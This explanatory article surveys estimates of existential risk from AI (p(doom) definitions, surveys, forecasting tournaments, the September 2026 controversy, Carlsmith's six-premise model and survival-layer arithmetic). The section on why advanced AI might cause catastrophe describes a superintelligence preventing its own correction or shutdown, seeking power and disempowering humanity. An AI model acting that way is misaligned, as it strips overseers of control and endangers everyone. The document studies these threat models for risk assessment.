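# The chance that AI alignment succeeds and the value of small reductions in existential risk

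## What is being estimated, and why the size of a change matters

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or some equally permanent loss of its prospects, and existential risk is the chance of one. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes pose some of that risk. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence poses far more, and they hope to reduce it through alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers, or humanity at large, intend. Nobody knows whether that work will succeed. Separately, some writers suggest that civilisations may tend not to last long, because astronomers have found no trace of others. Both topics bear on the practical question of whether a small reduction in existential risk is worth the money and working years it would take.

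The practical question took its present form around 2010, when readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued over whether to fund the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). SIAI was a small non-profit that worked towards "Friendly AI", the older name for an advanced system with the right goals. One of the readers' threads, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, drew more than 500 comments. The subject reached the general public in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

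### Catastrophe and probability

Many later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave in *Existential Risks*. He defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as horrible but endurable.

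"Extinction" is an imprecise term for existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life, so the catastrophe would be to die out early. The term is also too narrow, because it excludes a future in which AI systems permanently take all power but keep the remaining humans healthy and rich. *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, a LessWrong discussion, treats such permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, while granting that many people would not call it doom. Two people who expect the same future can therefore report very different risks because they define the catastrophe differently.

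The probabilities here are subjective, meaning that each measures how confident a person is, given what they know. They can't be calculated from past frequencies, because humanity has never gone extinct. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counts the test as an existential risk because people had to decide on the evidence they had then.

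A standard way to measure someone's confidence is to ask what odds they would accept in a bet, but Bostrom notes that this fails for extinction because nobody would be left to collect. The economist Tim Harford (2026) raises a similar difficulty in *The problem with P(doom)*. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock taught people to make a precise prediction, set a deadline and wait, but nobody would be alive to confirm a prediction that everyone dies. The harshest criticism comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), who argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that these numbers, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast, do not come from a validated model or method. If they are right, nobody should rely heavily on any particular figure. But the figures still have to be consistent with one another, and much confusion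 comes from people who accept the numbers and then combine them incorrectly.

### Why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe

The central worry is that an AI system will end up with a different goal from the one its developer intended, perhaps because nobody managed to spell out everything that people care about. The system need not hate anyone to be dangerous. If it is weak, the developer notices the problem and fixes it, but a system far more capable than any human (a "superintelligence") may be able to prevent the fix. It has a reason to, since it will not achieve its current goal if someone switches it off or rewrites it. In Bostrom's simplified example from 2002, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, in Tom's Guide, gives a more everyday example of a very capable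 system with a broad environmental goal and no grasp of what else humans value. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that people who build superintelligence without more robust alignment will permanently lose control of it, according to Axios.

Critics reply that such stories assume a great deal about what future systems will be able to do. Alignment in the narrow sense, making a system do what its user wants, also does nothing about the separate danger of misuse, since an aligned system will help a user who wants to cause a plague.

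### Four quantities

People slide between four things when they talk about the odds:

1. p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.
2. The probability that humanity survives.
3. The chance of success, meaning the probability that powerful AI, *if* someone builds it, is aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe.
4. The change that extra effort makes to any of these.

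An example with invented figures shows how they differ. Suppose there is a 40% probability that nobody ever builds powerful AI, and that if somebody does, alignment succeeds with probability 60%. For simplicity, suppose also that catastrophe happens whenever powerful AI is built and alignment fails, and never otherwise.

Suppose powerful AI never arrives in 40 of 100 possible futures. It arrives in the other 60, and alignment succeeds in 36 of those and fails in 24. Then p(doom) is 24%, survival is 76%, and the chance that alignment succeeds if powerful AI arrives is 36 out of 60, or 60%. This chance is not one minus p(doom), because 40 of the 76 futures in which humanity survives contain no powerful AI.

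Now suppose that nobody worked on alignment for its own sake, and that ordinary commercial engineering alone would succeed 45% of the time. Alignment then succeeds in 27 of the 60 futures and fails in 33. The chance of survival falls from 76% to 67%, so the dedicated effort adds 9 percentage points.

Someone advertising this effort could say that it raised the chance of success by 15 points, or that it cut p(doom) by 27% (from 33 to 24). Both statements are true, and they describe the same 9 futures. The effort matters only in those 9. In 40 of the others there is nothing to align, in 27 alignment would have worked anyway, and in 24 it fails regardless. An alignment researcher in this imaginary world is part of an effort with a 9% chance of saving humanity and a 91% chance of making no difference to whether it survives.

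Other interventions could reduce p(doom) by as much as alignment research does. In the world without dedicated effort, a treaty that raised the probability that nobody builds powerful AI from 40% to a little over 56% would bring p(doom) down to the same 24%. The chance of success would stay at 45%, so anyone who followed only one of the two numbers would misdescribe the change.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write down a fuller version of the sum, which simplifies to:

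$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \left[\,1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\,\right]$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, $p_2$ the probability that it then takes over, $p_3$ the probability that it is misaligned, and $p_4$ the probability that an initially aligned system is not corrigible (open to correction). The invented example is the special case where $p_1$ is 0.6, $p_2$ is 1, $p_3$ is 0.4 and $p_4$ is 0. Growiec and Prettner also distinguish three very different ways to survive, which a single survival probability combines. In the first, transformative AI never arrives and life goes on much as before. In the second, it arrives but does not take over, and the economy grows somewhat faster. They expect what they call cornucopia only in the third, where an aligned and corrigible AI takes over.

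In practice, people use the term p(doom) loosely. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, follows a New York Times article in tracing it to a Boston programmer in 2009. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as the subjective probability that AI causes existentially catastrophic outcomes, and says "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it for the probability of doom *given* artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a human in all areas. In the invented example, p(doom) is 40% if it is conditional on AGI and 24% if it is not. A commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, on the same forum, wants everyone to quote two numbers instead, the probability of AGI and the probability of doom if it comes.

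Christiano's figures from 2023 show how much the wording matters, even for one person. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reports that he gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in that time. Any of these could be called his "p(doom)". Of the 20 percentage points for mass death, 9 came from causes other than a takeover, such as more destructive wars.

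Estimates of p(doom) also depend on an assumption, usually unstated, about what people will do. Another commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that people treat the number as a fixed fact of nature, like the Planck constant, when it depends heavily on how humanity responds. A participant in *Yudkowsky on don't use p(doom)*, a LessWrong discussion, finds it more useful to estimate how likely a bad outcome is if alignment has a given difficulty and people adopt a given plan. The difference between the estimates with and without the plan is the change that the plan makes.

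### From a change in probability to a decision

That difference is what a decision needs. The basic formula is short:

$$\text{value of effort} = \text{change in probability} \times \text{what is at stake}$$

We then have to compare the result with the cost. Bostrom described the elements of this calculation in 2002, when he wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and if our actions can change that probability significantly.

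The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the formula in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. "Expected" here means the average over all the ways things could go. The figure is 0.001 times a world population of just over eight billion, which assumes that "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is 10% and falls by 0.1% *of itself*, it falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the expected number of lives saved is about 800,000, a tenth as many.

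Gowers counts only people alive today. Bostrom observes that including future generations multiplies the harm by a further factor, whose size depends on how much one discounts distant benefits. People fiercely dispute how large that factor should be, but the formula has the same form whatever its value.

The size of the change affects the cost per life saved. If eight billion lives are at stake, the 9-point change in the invented example saves 720 million lives in expectation. At a cost of $72 billion, also an invented figure, that is $100 per expected life saved. If the change were a thousand times smaller, at 0.009 points, and the total cost stayed the same, each expected life saved would cost $100,000, although the stakes and the danger would be little different. A donor who cares only about people alive today might well do better elsewhere in that case.

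The 9 points are the effect of everyone's effort combined. A donor deciding whether to give another thousand dollars needs the marginal reduction, which is how far one more unit of money or work would lower the probability of catastrophe. This may be smaller than the average if earlier researchers have already made the easy gains, or larger if the field is so small that each newcomer makes the others more productive. In the 2010 thread, one commenter told doubters to put their money wherever the marginal expected benefit per dollar was highest, which is the right rule but hard to apply. A contribution can even raise the risk. One SIAI donor in that thread thought his gifts helped dangerous AI a little, and hoped they helped friendly AI more.

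The table below keeps the 40% probability that nobody builds powerful AI and varies the rest. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Chance of success without the effort | Chance of success with it | p(doom) with it | Survival gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 45% | 60% | 24% | 9 points |
| Grim odds, effort helps | 2% | 7% | 55.8% | 3 points |
| Grim odds, effort barely helps | 6.9% | 7% | 55.8% | 0.06 points |
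| Good odds, effort helps | 90% | 95% | 3% | 3 points |
| Good odds, effort barely helps | 94.9% | 95% | 3% | 0.06 points |

In both rows with grim odds, alignment will probably fail and humanity will probably not survive, but the effort in one row is worth fifty times as much as the effort in the other. A high p(doom) therefore does not by itself make effort either worthless or valuable. In the rows where effort helps, the pessimist and the optimist both improve the odds by 3 percentage points. If their efforts also require the same resources, they have equally good reason to make them, even though they disagree about how good the odds were to begin with.

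The estimated probabilities do limit how much difference effort can make. Further effort cannot remove more risk than remains, so the optimist with a p(doom) of 3% can hope to reduce it by at most 3 percentage points. For the pessimist, past effort cannot have added more to the chance of survival than successful alignment now contributes, which is 4.2 points at a 7% chance of success. With eight billion lives at stake, though, reducing the risk by a single point saves 80 million lives in expectation.

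## What surveys, forecasters and researchers estimate

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from far below 1% to 99.99%. Some of the spread comes from real disagreement about AI, but some also arises because people answer different questions with different deadlines, and because some surveys reach mostly people who were already worried.

### AI researchers

The most familiar estimate of the risk from AI is 5%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, described the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,321 answered a question about how likely it was that AI would one day cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean of their answers was 16.2%, higher than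 the median because a minority gave very high figures.

Among respondents who answered other versions of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% put the risk above 10%, depending on the wording (Felton, 2024, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*). The typical answer was 5% both for a version limited to the next hundred years and for the version with no deadline. Respondents may expect the danger to arrive this century if it arrives at all, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

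AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. On the general question, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The doubling is weak evidence of a large change in opinion, because many people answer in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. About half the respondents to one of the 2023 wordings had also already answered above 10%. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings, with 1,489 answers in all, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

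The sample has obvious weaknesses. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and about a tenth of the recipients replied, which left 1,580 usable respondents after it removed people invited by mistake. Nobody knows whether the people who didn't reply hold similar views. AI Impacts suspects that the survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the venues it drew on. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. The survey's leader complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the survey is.

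In the same survey, two definitions that sound nearly the same produced dates 56 years apart. The researchers expected an even chance by 2042 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gap was even wider in 2023, at 69 years. It adds that reframing a question can move the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. There is no reason to expect estimates of the probability of extinction to be less sensitive to definitions and framing.

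Answers also depend on whether the question mentions extinction. In a different study, more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio notes that this doesn't refute the AI Impacts figures, since a person can think an extreme outcome has a 10% chance and still worry more from day to day about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Still, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. They agreed much less about speed, with 34% saying they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed faster than now over the next five years and 34% if it progressed more slowly.

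Two smaller surveys from the autumn of 2026 found a similar division. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, and others called the risk low. A third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number, so an average would exclude them.

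### The same question put to other respondents

Different groups can give very different answers to roughly the same question. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, and a median between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The main reason is probably self-selection, because people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it. But the Harvard version also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and it was asked after more than two years of further AI progress.

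In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the 2023 question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk ran every query five times, asking for a probability, a 90% confidence range, a main cause and a short explanation. The median across models was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 human researchers. The models picked loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

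Kauk doesn't treat these as 241 independent opinions, because the models' training data probably included published polls of experts, and developers' choices in aligning the models also shape the answers. 18% of the explanations explicitly mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An average of what humans have written would look similar, and readers who consult several chatbots could come to believe in a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

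A simple echo doesn't explain every pattern. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Extra reasoning hardly changed the best estimate but raised the top of the range. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. Kauk treats these findings only as associations. Price is a crude proxy for capability, and he used a single English prompt.

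### People who work on existential risk

People who think about the subject full time give higher numbers than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so these figures also cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and all other causes.

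The attendees did not all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count humanity as disempowered if humans' preferences on reflection still had a major influence on the future.

As with Christiano's figures, one person's estimate can vary widely depending on such distinctions. In a comment on the results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, who guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction.

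The summit survey also asked where extra resources should go, which is closer to what a donor needs to know. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), attendees gave +0.78 to work against AI-assisted human takeovers, such as a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 to work against takeover by misaligned AI. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less. When attendees could pick up to three fields for significantly more investment, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. Attendees as a group thought the danger was very large but did not think the next dollar should go to alignment research, which is consistent if they believe that other work is more neglected or more likely to help.

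One critic complained that the organisers had presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders, after inviting people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas and giving them memos by its leading figures. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most attention. Another commenter said that researchers who think AGI is far off, or who care mainly about present harms, are unlikely to attend such a meeting. The first critic also pointed out that the question about resources was ambiguous, because some people may have divided a fixed budget, in which case something had to score below zero, while others may have voted for everything to grow.

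Few surveys ask about alignment failures separately from misuse, but a 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on the long-term future of AI did. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called SIAI until 2013) asked them how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. A companion question asked about the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The gap may mean that respondents expected some alignment failures that even plenty of research would not prevent, although a difference between two medians is weak evidence for that.

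These answers don't give the chance of success directly. If the respondents were nearly certain that somebody would eventually build powerful AI, a 30% chance of failure implies about a 70% chance of success. If they doubted that anybody would, the implied chance of success is lower.

Another survey from the same period drew 75 responses from an overlapping population. It asked about existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including misuse, and the median was only 10%, with a mean of 23%. A consistent person could not rate a broad outcome as less likely than a narrow one it includes, so the two groups must have differed or the forms must have influenced their answers. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey worked at MIRI, whose staff gave a mean of 80%, compared with one of 43 in the second. Without MIRI staff and those who named no employer, the first survey's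 median was still 26%, so MIRI explains only part of the difference. The answer format may also have contributed. The first survey let people enter any number, while the second offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and just two above 90%, which may have suggested that small answers were normal.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Subject experts aren't necessarily good at prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares them with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. It published the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in July 2023. Nobody can wait for the outcomes of long-run questions, such as those about 2100, so the institute gave participants an incentive to be careful by rewarding them for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

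The institute now also runs a monthly panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports the results. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts from the tournament and the panel.

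| Outcome caused by AI | Who forecast it | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | Tournament superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | Tournament AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
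| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Tournament superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Tournament AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the tournament, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and two hundred times for 2030. The definition of the outcome matters nearly as much, since the same AI experts gave 12% to a catastrophe by 2100 and 3% to extinction. Individual estimates also vary enormously around the medians. Even without the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

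A critic of the tournament suspects that its reading material influenced the experts through anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number seen earlier. The organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The superforecasters received the same list but gave far lower estimates, which the critic explains by saying they are better at resisting anchoring.

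The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes long discussions between a group of people concerned about AI and a group of sceptics. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its views much. They disagreed far less when the institute widened the question to cover the next thousand years and any severe harm, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group then gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

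LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts did to a smaller AI disaster, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. So the superforecasters in the tournament may well have expected AI disasters too, and doubted mainly that one would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger found an error in how the institute had framed one of the panel's questions, and the institute revised its report.

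A survey can sound much more alarming if it sets a far lower bar for "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 international experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of these each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. A million deaths counted as catastrophic, as did $100 billion in losses with no deaths. By comparison, a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. When the experts assumed that people would take pragmatic precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five.

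Tetlock and others have also begun to automate the forecasting. The institute's Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) uses AI forecasters to predict disasters of different sizes, starting at a thousand deaths. According to Harford, they put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. These figures are close to those of LEAP's human experts, although such systems may share the weakness Kauk found and repeat what people have already published. Harford sees an advantage in including smaller disasters, because people can check those forecasts against what happens and may learn something about the larger disasters from the results.

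### The controversy of September 2026

Most people had not heard these numbers before 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early training of models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a thread on X (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out. He also said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

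Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Many commentators treated Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or an advertisement for the power of Anthropic's products, a few weeks before a stock market flotation that could value the company at $2 trillion. Coxon had already denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. Axios pointed out that prominent researchers had been giving similar figures for years, and that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders heard it as they would an engineer's warning that one aircraft in ten will crash. In the same week, Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

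The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) soon merged claims by Coxon and Hubinger into a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". Coxon had written about the end of the decade, 2030, without giving a probability. Hubinger had given a probability, but for the next ten years, to 2036. The article itself reported Hubinger correctly.

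Over the following weeks, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade itself does not call the sample representative. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams were over-represented. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

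Other figures come from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a Business Today interview with Nate Soares of MIRI, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The last repeats a press report about Marcus Williams of OpenAI, so his number is second-hand. The estimates are hard to rank once their terms are taken into account.

| Person | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Estimate |
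|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Neel Nanda | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Nate Soares | Humans may not be around | Next ten years | Over 50% |
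| Marcus Williams | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Yann LeCun | "Doom", undefined | None given | Far less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave his figure in 2025, and the outcome it describes need not involve extinction. Williams's 70% assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so if he expects them to act, he may be more optimistic overall than Irving. Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% on CNN in August 2026 and added that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, also calls every such number a wild guess, though he is confident that the probability is small. Scribner lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the other extreme, with an estimate of 99.99%.

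Hubinger and Irving might not disagree, even though their numbers look far apart. If the risk is 10% in every decade, the chance of surviving the 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100 is 0.9^7.4, or 46%, so the total risk is 54%. If the risk is 10% in the next decade and almost zero afterwards, the total risk by 2100 is barely above 10%. Hubinger's statement is compatible with both scenarios, and Irving named no date.

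The results of public polls can also be mistaken for probabilities. According to SmarterArticles, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said "somewhat" or "very" likely. The 53% is the share of people who chose those answers, and "somewhat likely" may mean 10% to one of them and 60% to another.

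## How an estimate is built from steps, and how far to trust it

Most of the estimates that made headlines in September 2026 came with no explanation of how they were reached. A few researchers have instead split the question into smaller ones, estimated a probability for each, and multiplied the probabilities. The result is still a guess, but readers can find an assumption they disagree with, replace it, and see how much the final estimate changes.

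### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the funder Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so Carlsmith thinks such systems may seek it whether or not anyone wants them to. He then estimates how likely this is to end in catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in his list assumes all the earlier premises are true.

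| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
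| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. One concerns how hard it is to build safe systems. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. The other premise concerns how far the problem would grow. He points out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control. He thinks the world might respond effectively after damage on that scale, though he is far from certain that it would.

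The total is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He asks readers not to put much trust in the figures. When he used low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

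The probabilities of the individual premises need not have changed much for the total to double. If the 65% figures become 75%, the 80% becomes 92% and the 40% figures become 46%, the total risk rises from about 5% to 10.4%. Few people could say with any confidence whether 40% or 46% is the better guess for one of these premises.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

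- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau").
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (a "cultural plateau").
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity (alignment).
- Some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them (oversight).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, one at a time. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed only if all four land tails. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. They work through the figures of several imaginary people rather than committing to one set.

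| Person | Technical barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist's figure is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, and the pessimist's is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and they end up 6,561 times apart on the chance of destruction. (Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, which is a slip. Survival is 99.99% for one and 34% for the other, about three times as high.)

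The moderate optimist and the alignment fan both put the chance that alignment succeeds at 50%, but one's p(doom) is more than three times the other's. They disagree about whether anyone will build extremely powerful AI, and about whether oversight would work if alignment failed. So we can infer very little from a person's p(doom) about how likely they think alignment is to succeed.

None of these figures can be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%. His estimate only runs to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead. They also count destruction by terrorists who misuse AI, which he leaves out.

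Cappelen and colleagues argue that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a scientific barrier or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI. That leaves a 20% chance that it arrives, so to keep the total risk under 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. The arithmetic is right, but the argument only persuades people who think 75% is too confident. An engineer who thinks companies will fix misbehaving AI as routinely as they fix other faulty products might say 95%, which gives a total risk of 1%. The case for a substantial risk therefore depends on the specific problems that Cappelen and colleagues raise for each way of surviving, such as the difficulty of getting every country to keep to a ban when each could gain by breaking it.

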